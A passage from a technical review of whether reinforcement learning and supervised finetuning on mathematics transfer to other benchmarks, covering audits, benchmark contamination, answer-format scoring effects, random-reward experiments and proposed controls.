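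With about 140,000 answers per model on LegalBench, a score change of about 0.4 points is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A significant change is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but it could still be due to variation between training runs or changes in how a model formats its answers.

### Training on one domain at a time

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepScaleR's base model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. This experiment serves as a check on the audit. The table shows the base model's accuracy in percent and each copy's change in percentage points on eight of the 16 benchmarks.

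| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics copy | Code copy | Other-fields copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
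| FinBench | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

The copy trained on mathematics improved on all four mathematics benchmarks and on six of the seven coding benchmarks. Training on code didn't help mathematics in the same way. The copy trained on other fields got worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that the subjects in that domain have too little in common for training on some to help with the rest.

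The mathematics copy and the code copy both got significantly worse outside their own domains, which seems to confirm the audit, but the mathematics copy's whole loss comes from FinBench. Without that benchmark, its pooled accuracy outside mathematics doesn't fall. All three copies lost accuracy on FinBench, including the one trained on fields other than mathematics and code, so something about RL on this base model seems to lower FinBench accuracy whatever the training subject.

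Hu and colleagues also tested the model at intervals during the mathematics training. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. A steady decline is less likely to be chance than a difference in a single comparison, but this one too comes mostly from FinBench, where accuracy kept falling while accuracy on LegalBench stayed level.

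The paper may not have tested its models consistently. It lists two models trained on mathematics for one pass through the data, apparently with the same settings. One scored 87.1% on MATH-500 and the other 72.6%, which is 11.6 points below the base model. The second model still has a pooled gain of 4.5 points in mathematics because it did much better on GSM8K and AMC. A change in the test procedure seems more likely than a real difference of 14.5 points. If the procedure did change, the base model's old score was no longer a fair comparison.

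### GSM8K as home ground

Hu and colleagues count GSM8K as in-domain for any model trained on mathematics. By their definition, the MATH-trained agents of Subramaniam and colleagues showed an in-domain improvement on GSM8K. Subramaniam and colleagues called this kind of result zero-shot generalization. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who misses the difference will think the two papers' conclusions disagree.

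The audit includes five models trained only on mathematics. Of the three that started at 74.7% on GSM8K, DeepScaleR gained 7.6 points, STILL-3 gained 6.2 and Open-RS3 gained 0.7. The other two started above 90% and each lost about a point. Even "in-domain" training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve grade-school arithmetic, especially in models that already score high.

DeepCoder, which started from the same base model as DeepScaleR but trained only on code, gained 10.1 points on GSM8K. It also beat DeepScaleR on the other three mathematics benchmarks. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on code lost 4.7 points on GSM8K, so training on code can evidently help or hurt, depending on the training recipe. Labels such as "mathematics" and "code" predict the result less well than was assumed when the audit was designed.

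A training set's label can also hide a direct overlap with the benchmark used for testing. MetaMath, a popular collection of mathematics problems for finetuning, draws mainly on GSM8K and MATH. Its data includes rewritten GSM8K training problems, so the GSM8K score of a model trained on it doesn't measure transfer between datasets.

### Gains after 817 examples

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (July 2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared five ways of teaching a model mathematics. They tested some released models and trained others themselves.

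Conventional supervised finetuning on short solutions transferred badly. Mistral 7B finetuned on MetaMath mixed with ordinary conversations scored 72.4% on GSM8K, compared with 40.7% for a copy finetuned on conversations alone. However, it scored lower than the copy on six of eight general reasoning tests, and its average across all eight was 1.2 points lower. Further pretraining on mathematical text had mixed effects. One model improved on six of the eight tests, while another improved on four but lost 1.3 points on average.

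SFT on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct finetuned on only 817 mathematics problems, with solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work. A similar model, s1.1, was trained on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in s1.1's training data to about 419 tokens on average, and trained a third model on the same questions with the shortened solutions. In the table, accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives the average answer length in tokens.

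| Test | Base model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, short solutions | Length, base → LIMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 95.9 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 252 → 1,165 |
| MATH | 82.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 496 → 2,012 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 414 → 2,303 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 443 → 3,990 |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 | 254 → 892 |
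| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 | 683 → 2,710 |
| CRUX (tracing programs) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 167 → 2,390 |
| HumanEval | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 173 → 228 |

LIMO improved on all six tests outside mathematics and got slightly worse on GSM8K. Its 817 mathematics problems probably didn't teach a 32-billion-parameter model much about logic puzzles. Zhou and colleagues think the training activated a habit of long reasoning, which the model then used in every subject. In the LogiQA example they give, the base model followed one line of argument to a wrong answer, while LIMO reconsidered its intermediate steps, tried other approaches and reached the correct answer.

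The short-solution model's results support this explanation, because it was trained on the same questions as s1.1 and lost accuracy on seven of the eight tests. The HumanEval results are also consistent with it, since LIMO's answers on that test hardly got longer and its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

Longer answers weren't always better. On CRUX, s1.1's answers were about 14 times as long as the base model's, but it scored 3.4 points lower. GPT-4o's rewriting also changed the writing style as well as the length. As with the models trained by Ren and colleagues, some of the gain may come simply from using more tokens. A vote over several of the base model's answers could have tested this.

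RL on mathematics also improved accuracy in other subjects, and answer length explains less of the improvement there. Zhou and colleagues tested the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B after RL on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA with no change in answer length, and from 79.8% to 91.4% on HumanEval with answers less than half as long. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's own finetuned version, scored similarly, with 65.4% and 87.2%. So RL on mathematics may have done much of what ordinary finetuning does, such as teaching the model to answer the question and stop.

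### Why correlated scores don't show transfer

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. This correlation doesn't show that improving a model on MATH will also improve it on GSM8K.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 40%, 70% and 95% on GSM8K and 10%, 40% and 75% on MATH. The scores on the two benchmarks are almost perfectly correlated because each new model was larger and had better training data than the last. If someone then finetunes the oldest model on MATH and raises its MATH score to 20%, we can't tell from the correlation whether its GSM8K score will change, because the finetuning changed neither the model's size nor its pretraining. Epoch AI warns about this source of correlation, noting that models released years apart differ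 on almost any task.

Several groups have looked for a single factor behind the scores, as psychologists did with human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one that accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds one that accounts for almost 70%, along with up to two smaller factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and warns that improving one ability might impair another.

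*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested how much of the common factor is due to newer models being better. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, one factor explained 90% of the variance. After the trend with release date was removed, it still explained 77%. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the common factor, but differences in size, budget and data between models released at the same time could explain some of the rest. Krakauer stresses that the sample is small and that the models are not independent, since developers build on earlier models, train on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks.

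Size may be the most important of these shared causes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns modeled size as affecting several abilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error. This model predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than an approach that extracts abilities from the scores alone. Finetuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a correlation that comes from size gives no reason to expect gains from finetuning to transfer.

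The opposite mistake is to read a trade-off into what remains after removing the common factor. Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, including the one between GSM8K and MATH, and he takes the stable ones as signs of real trade-offs. But removing the factor produces negative correlations by arithmetic. When *K* benchmarks contribute equally to the factor, each model's remainders add up to zero. If the remainders have equal variance σ² and average correlation *r*, then

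$$0 = K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\,r\,\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five benchmarks, the expected average remainder is −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. A negative remainder for GSM8K and MATH is therefore not evidence that improving at one makes a model worse at the other. Individual remainders also vary with the models and benchmarks chosen. The remainder between GSM8K and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, is negative in Krakauer's four-benchmark analysis, while *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a positive one and attributes it to shared scientific and mathematical content.

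An audit tests transfer more directly than ordinary scores do because it measures each model's change from its base model. In the scores published by Hu and colleagues, the correlation across the 18 models between the change on GSM8K and the change on MATH-500 is only 0.11. The true correlation could be much higher, because the sample is small and several base models didn't answer in a readable form. Still, 0.11 suggests a much weaker link than the correlations between ordinary scores do.

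### What the benchmarks measure

Whether any of these gains are gains in reasoning depends on the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which they measure what their makers or users say they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

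Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as a worked example and judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. A GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic together, and the score doesn't show which of them a model lacks. They suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires. An experimenter could then check whether a model trained on MATH improved most on the problems that need the most logic.

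A valid test should also correlate more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. The evidence that benchmarks measure separate abilities is thin. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component and a borderline second one, on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. If ordinary scores barely distinguish benchmark categories, a gain outside mathematics may reflect the same ability as a gain in mathematics.

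The term "general reasoning" also covers different things in the two audits. Hu and colleagues tested models on medicine, law, finance and claims about tables, where a model often needs facts that it cannot work out by reasoning. Zhou and colleagues relied more on logic puzzles and other problems that can be solved from the question alone. Longer reasoning should help more with the second kind, so Hu and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion and Zhou and colleagues' optimistic one may both be right for the problems they tested.

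Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format, so that formatting failures aren't counted as reasoning failures. A base model that scores 4.3% on true-or-false questions would need this test before any claim about transfer.

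## Tests for leaked problems, answer format and existing ability

A model can score higher on GSM8K after training on MATH without learning any new reasoning skill. It may have seen the GSM8K problems in pretraining and become better at recalling the answers. It may have started to write its answers in the place the scoring program checks. Or it may already have been able to solve the problems, so that almost any training would have brought the ability out. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, and each accounts for large gains in some models.

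### Leaked problems

One way to detect leaked problems is to write new ones and compare scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a dataset of about 1,200 problems that human writers matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both, so leakage can't explain much of their high GSM8K scores.

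GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns existing problems into templates and fills in new values. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model did worse when the numbers changed. This could mean that the models had memorized the originals, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. For example, sharing 1,064 cookies among 19 people is harder than sharing 96 among 16.

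Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly for memorized text by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could write the rest. One MATH problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given this fragment, Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed it as a different problem.

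The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%, in percent.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two datasets are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen were good at guessing how competition problems end, it should have completed some of their problems too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems and 2.0% of the LiveMathBench ones. This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in its training data. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3 models. These tests didn't include GSM8K.

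Many of the transfer experiments use Qwen models, so it matters whether subtracting the base model's score removes the effect of leakage. Suppose a share *c* of the target problems leaked, the model recalls the answer to a leaked problem with probability *r*, and it solves any problem it can't recall with probability *s*. Recall only helps on problems the model would otherwise get wrong, so its accuracy is

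$$A = s + c\,r\,(1-s)$$

Suppose half the problems are leaked, with *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.4. The base model then scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 46%. If training raises *s* to 0.5 and leaves recall (*r*) unchanged, the score rises to 55%. The transfer gain is 9 points, compared with 10 on fresh problems, so the leakage has little effect on the measured gain.

If training instead leaves *s* at 0.4 but raises *r* to 0.5, the score is again 55% and the gain again 9 points, but there would be no gain on fresh problems. The subtraction therefore works only if training doesn't make the model better at recalling answers.

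### Answer format

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that forty steps of GRPO on MATH raised the GSM8K score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 13.9% to 26.4%. The strict scoring program counted an answer only if it followed "####", the marker before the final answer in GSM8K's own solutions. The untrained model wrote this marker in only 26.3% of its responses, and the trained model in 36.8%. With a more lenient program, the untrained model scored 50.5%, nearly twice the trained model's strict score. Measuring how much of the 12.5-point gain comes from better answers would require scoring the trained model leniently too.

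Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, made this comparison for models trained on GSM8K itself. Their strict program reads the first number after "####". Their lenient one does the same but falls back on the last number in the response if there is no marked answer. The two gains are related by

$$\text{strict gain} = \text{lenient gain} + \text{reduction in the gap between the two scores}$$

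The table gives results for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with strict accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Model and prompt | Strict accuracy | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1 → 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4 → 74.5 | +20.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one worked example | 55.5 → 72.3 | +16.8 | +3.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2 → 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
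| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 → 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6 → 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |

Rewording the prompt raised the smallest Qwen model's strict score by 43 points without any training. RL on GSM8K raised lenient scores much less than strict ones, but the lenient gains are clearly above zero for three of the four models, so the training did more than change the answer format.

The lenient program can also make mistakes, such as picking up a number that the model didn't mean as its answer, so Chang and colleagues asked two people to judge a sample of the responses. For the smallest Qwen model, their judgments put the gain in correct answers between 2.1 and 4.8 points, which fits the lenient score. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30 points. These results are enough to show that the 64-point gain is mostly format, but not that the answers improved.

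The effect depends on which answer format the model uses before training. When Chang and colleagues asked for and rewarded boxed answers instead of "####", the same Qwen model gained only 6.9 points, because it already boxed its answers.

This matters for transfer because MATH solutions end with a boxed answer, while GSM8K solutions give the answer after "####". Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to box its answers, then asked it to use "####" instead. It had done so in 95% of responses before training, but this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs, because the model usually kept boxing its answers. A strict grading program could therefore miss a real transfer gain from MATH to GSM8K, or even report a loss.

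A model can use the required marker and still write the wrong answer after it. One of the models trained on GSM8K was told to use "####" when tested on MATH-500. In 67 of 500 responses, it put the correct answer in a box but a wrong one after the marker. In one case it derived −50 and then wrote "#### 50", perhaps because GSM8K answers are hardly ever negative.

Small changes in answer layout can change a score by as much as many published transfer gains. In *R³L* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K when it had to box its answer and 66.5% when it had to put its reasoning and answer inside tags. After GRPO training on DAPO, another mathematics dataset, the scores fell to 57.6% and 47.4%. Accuracy fell by at least 16 points in both layouts, so the choice of layout doesn't explain the loss.

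### Format in tests outside mathematics

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much of the apparent transfer from mathematics to other subjects comes from answer format. Lyu collected answers from four released models trained with RL and from their 7-billion-parameter base models. Lyu then scored the same answers with different extractors, which are programs that find the final answer in a response. Some extractors look only for a boxed answer, or look for one first. Lyu's own extractor also accepts answers stated in ordinary text, such as "The correct answer is B".

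On three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge), the average gain from RL was 22.5 points with the public extractors. With Lyu's extractor, the gain on the same answers was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from answer format. The base models mostly stated their answers in text, while the RL models more often put them in a box. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, the share due to format was 77%.

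The choice of answer extractor can determine whether there is a measured gain. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, one RL model gained 30.6 points with extractors that read only the boxed answer. It gained 1.0 point with an extractor that also picks up letters from the text, and lost 1.8 points with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:".

The 82% share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, format contributed almost no gain when the extractors read only the box, because both the base models and the RL models boxed nearly all their answers. Whether the base model already uses the layout that the test requires explains the difference from Chang and colleagues' results. Huan and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness on ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%.

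Lyu also cites *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang, Duan and Liu, 2026), which trained models on GSM8K and found that what transferred to MATH-500 was mostly format.

### Ten corrupted examples

Supervised finetuning can produce similar gains from very little data. Yang and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions, 20 times over, then repeated the training with the content damaged in various ways. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites this experiment as evidence that supervised finetuning may mainly teach models to imitate a format. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

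| Ten training examples | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 59.4 | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 83.6 | 69.8 |
| Solutions with garbled text | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| Mismatched solutions | 67.6 | 48.4 |
| Final answers only | 2.6 | 16.8 |

Wrong answers probably aren't better training data than correct ones. Five repeats with different sets of ten correct solutions averaged 89.9% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the 84.2% in the table seems unusually low.

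The content of the training solutions mattered more on the harder dataset, MATH-500. Training on garbled solutions produced 83% of the gain from training on correct ones on GSM8K but only 38% on MATH-500, where training on mismatched solutions made the model worse than no training. Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step layout of a solution, so their result doesn't separate the effect of putting the answer in the right place from the effect of writing out the steps, which can improve the answer itself. The model trained on final answers alone did extremely badly, perhaps because it stopped writing steps.

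The effect was almost absent in some other models. With ten correct solutions, Mistral 7B went from 8.0% to 8.9% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at about 22%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough ability of its own to benefit. The ten examples also came from problems chosen to resemble each test, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between datasets. But if garbled solutions can raise a model's GSM8K score by 21 points, a gain of that size after training on MATH is not, by itself, evidence of better reasoning.

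### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested RL with rewards that carried no useful information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in a box added 13.8.

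Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

A random reward contains no information about which solutions are right, so any consistent effect must have another cause. One candidate is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Wu and colleagues argue that only the lower limit then has any effect, so clipping tends to raise the probability of such tokens. Training would then strengthen whatever the model is already likely to write.

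On a leaked problem, clipping could strengthen the memorized answer. Shao and colleagues instead proposed that it strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code, which often leads to correct answers.

Wu and colleagues tested the memorization account on problems that can't have leaked. They generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time, with either five or ten steps of calculation. Few answers match a long decimal exactly, so they gave partial credit for being close. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true one, the reward is

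$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a true answer of 100, an answer of 100.2 gets about 0.9.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems explain the gains on MATH-500. Another 2026 paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, also attributes the gains to memorization.

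The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because leakage isn't the only difference between long decimal calculations and MATH problems. The calculations also offer less scope for reasoning in code or choosing a better method. Format also affected the original result. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, a set of markers placed around the question, greatly lowered the untrained model's MATH-500 score. Much of the gain from RL only brought the model back to its score without the template.

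### Replies to the memorization account

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. A stronger model also writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less harm. The researchers believe their training data was new to Qwen2.5-Math, but Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned about leaked test problems, which clean training data doesn't rule out.

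Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can also help on newly generated grade-school problems, and in OLMo-2, a model in which they had supposedly failed. They compared versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. After general pretraining comes mid-training, in which the developers use a selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused text. Only then did random rewards begin to produce large gains.

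To check that this difference came from the model, Mao and colleagues trained two versions, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training version had written the answers, the pretraining version gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the mid-training version gained 13.7. When the pretraining version had written them, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively.

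The 4.5-point average comes almost entirely from the best of those 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point average doesn't depend on a single run in this way.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after "####". Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They take this as evidence that the instruction brings out an ability the model already has. One would also expect these results if training mainly taught the model to put its answer after "####". A scoring program that accepts answers in other formats could help distinguish these explanations.

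Leaked problems probably don't fully explain the effect of random rewards, although they may explain much of it for Qwen on MATH-500. The OLMo-2 results suggest that a model's response depends on what it learned shortly before RL, not just on its model family.

### Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. One problem can't contain the methods needed for the hundreds of others that the model learned to solve, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. The researchers estimated that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained came from something other than correcting the answer format. They also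 reported improvements in a Llama model, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

Repeated attempts offer another way to look for existing ability. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises that rate to 50%, the model's score on a single attempt improves greatly, even though the untrained model could already find the solution. Lyu cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that RL models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. This suggests that RL had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

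Finetuning can extend what a model can do, but a higher score on one attempt isn't enough to show that it has. When trained with correct rewards, Wu and colleagues' arithmetic model did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once, and one in which models combined simple skills to solve more complex problems.

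### Wrong answers in GSM8K

Errors in the test set limit how much any model can improve. If a share *e* of the reference answers are wrong and the model never happens to match them, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

At Cobbe and colleagues' upper estimate of 2%, about 26 of the 1,319 test problems have wrong answers, and a perfect model would score 98%. Vendrow and colleagues later checked by hand the test problems where a leading model disagreed with the reference answer. Their revised version, GSM8K-Platinum (2025), corrects 10 answers and drops 110 problems, mostly because the wording was ambiguous. The share of unreliable problems may therefore be much higher than 2%, although a model can still give the expected answer to an ambiguous question.

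Wrong reference answers hardly affect the gain measured for the Mistral agents. If 2% of the answers were wrong, a true gain of 3.4 points would appear as 3.3. The errors matter much more for Qwen3-8B, which scored 93.4% before training on hard MATH problems. It missed about 87 problems, and if 26 of those had wrong reference answers, nearly a third of its apparent room for improvement didn't exist.

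A model can exceed the ceiling by remembering wrong reference answers. A model that gives the mistaken reference answer to the problem about Tina's sodas may have made the same slip as the writer, but a model that often matches wrong reference answers has probably seen them before.

### Controls for a test from MATH to GSM8K

To rule out recall, an experimenter can test the base model and the MATH-trained model on GSM8K and on new problems of the same kind. If the gain from training is much smaller on the new problems, recall is a likely cause. This comparison needs a lot of data. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the problems, then even with all 1,319 GSM8K problems and an unlimited supply of new ones, the two gains would have to differ by about 3.5 points for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. That is slightly more than the whole gain of the Mistral agents. An additional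 check that takes less work is to give both models truncated GSM8K problems, which would show whether training on MATH had made the problems easier to recall.

To check for effects of answer format, the experimenter should save every response and score it with both a strict and a lenient extractor, as Lyu recommends. It also helps to report how often each model puts its answer in the required place, and to run the test with both boxed answers and "####". A gain that appears under only one layout or one extractor probably comes from a change in format. A worked example in the prompt may show the base model the same layout without any training, but Yang and colleagues found that two examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 28.1%, so the experimenter should test the prompt on the base model first.

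Testing for existing ability requires a second model trained on the same MATH problems for the same number of updates, but with random rewards. The difference between its GSM8K score and that of the model trained with correct rewards shows how much the information about correctness contributed. Subramaniam and colleagues used no such control for their agents. The equivalent would be finetuning the agents on randomly chosen answers instead of those that matched the vote. Random rewards can occasionally produce a very large gain, so both kinds of training need several runs. They also need at least two model families, preferably including one whose pretraining data is public, so that the experimenter can search that data for GSM8K.
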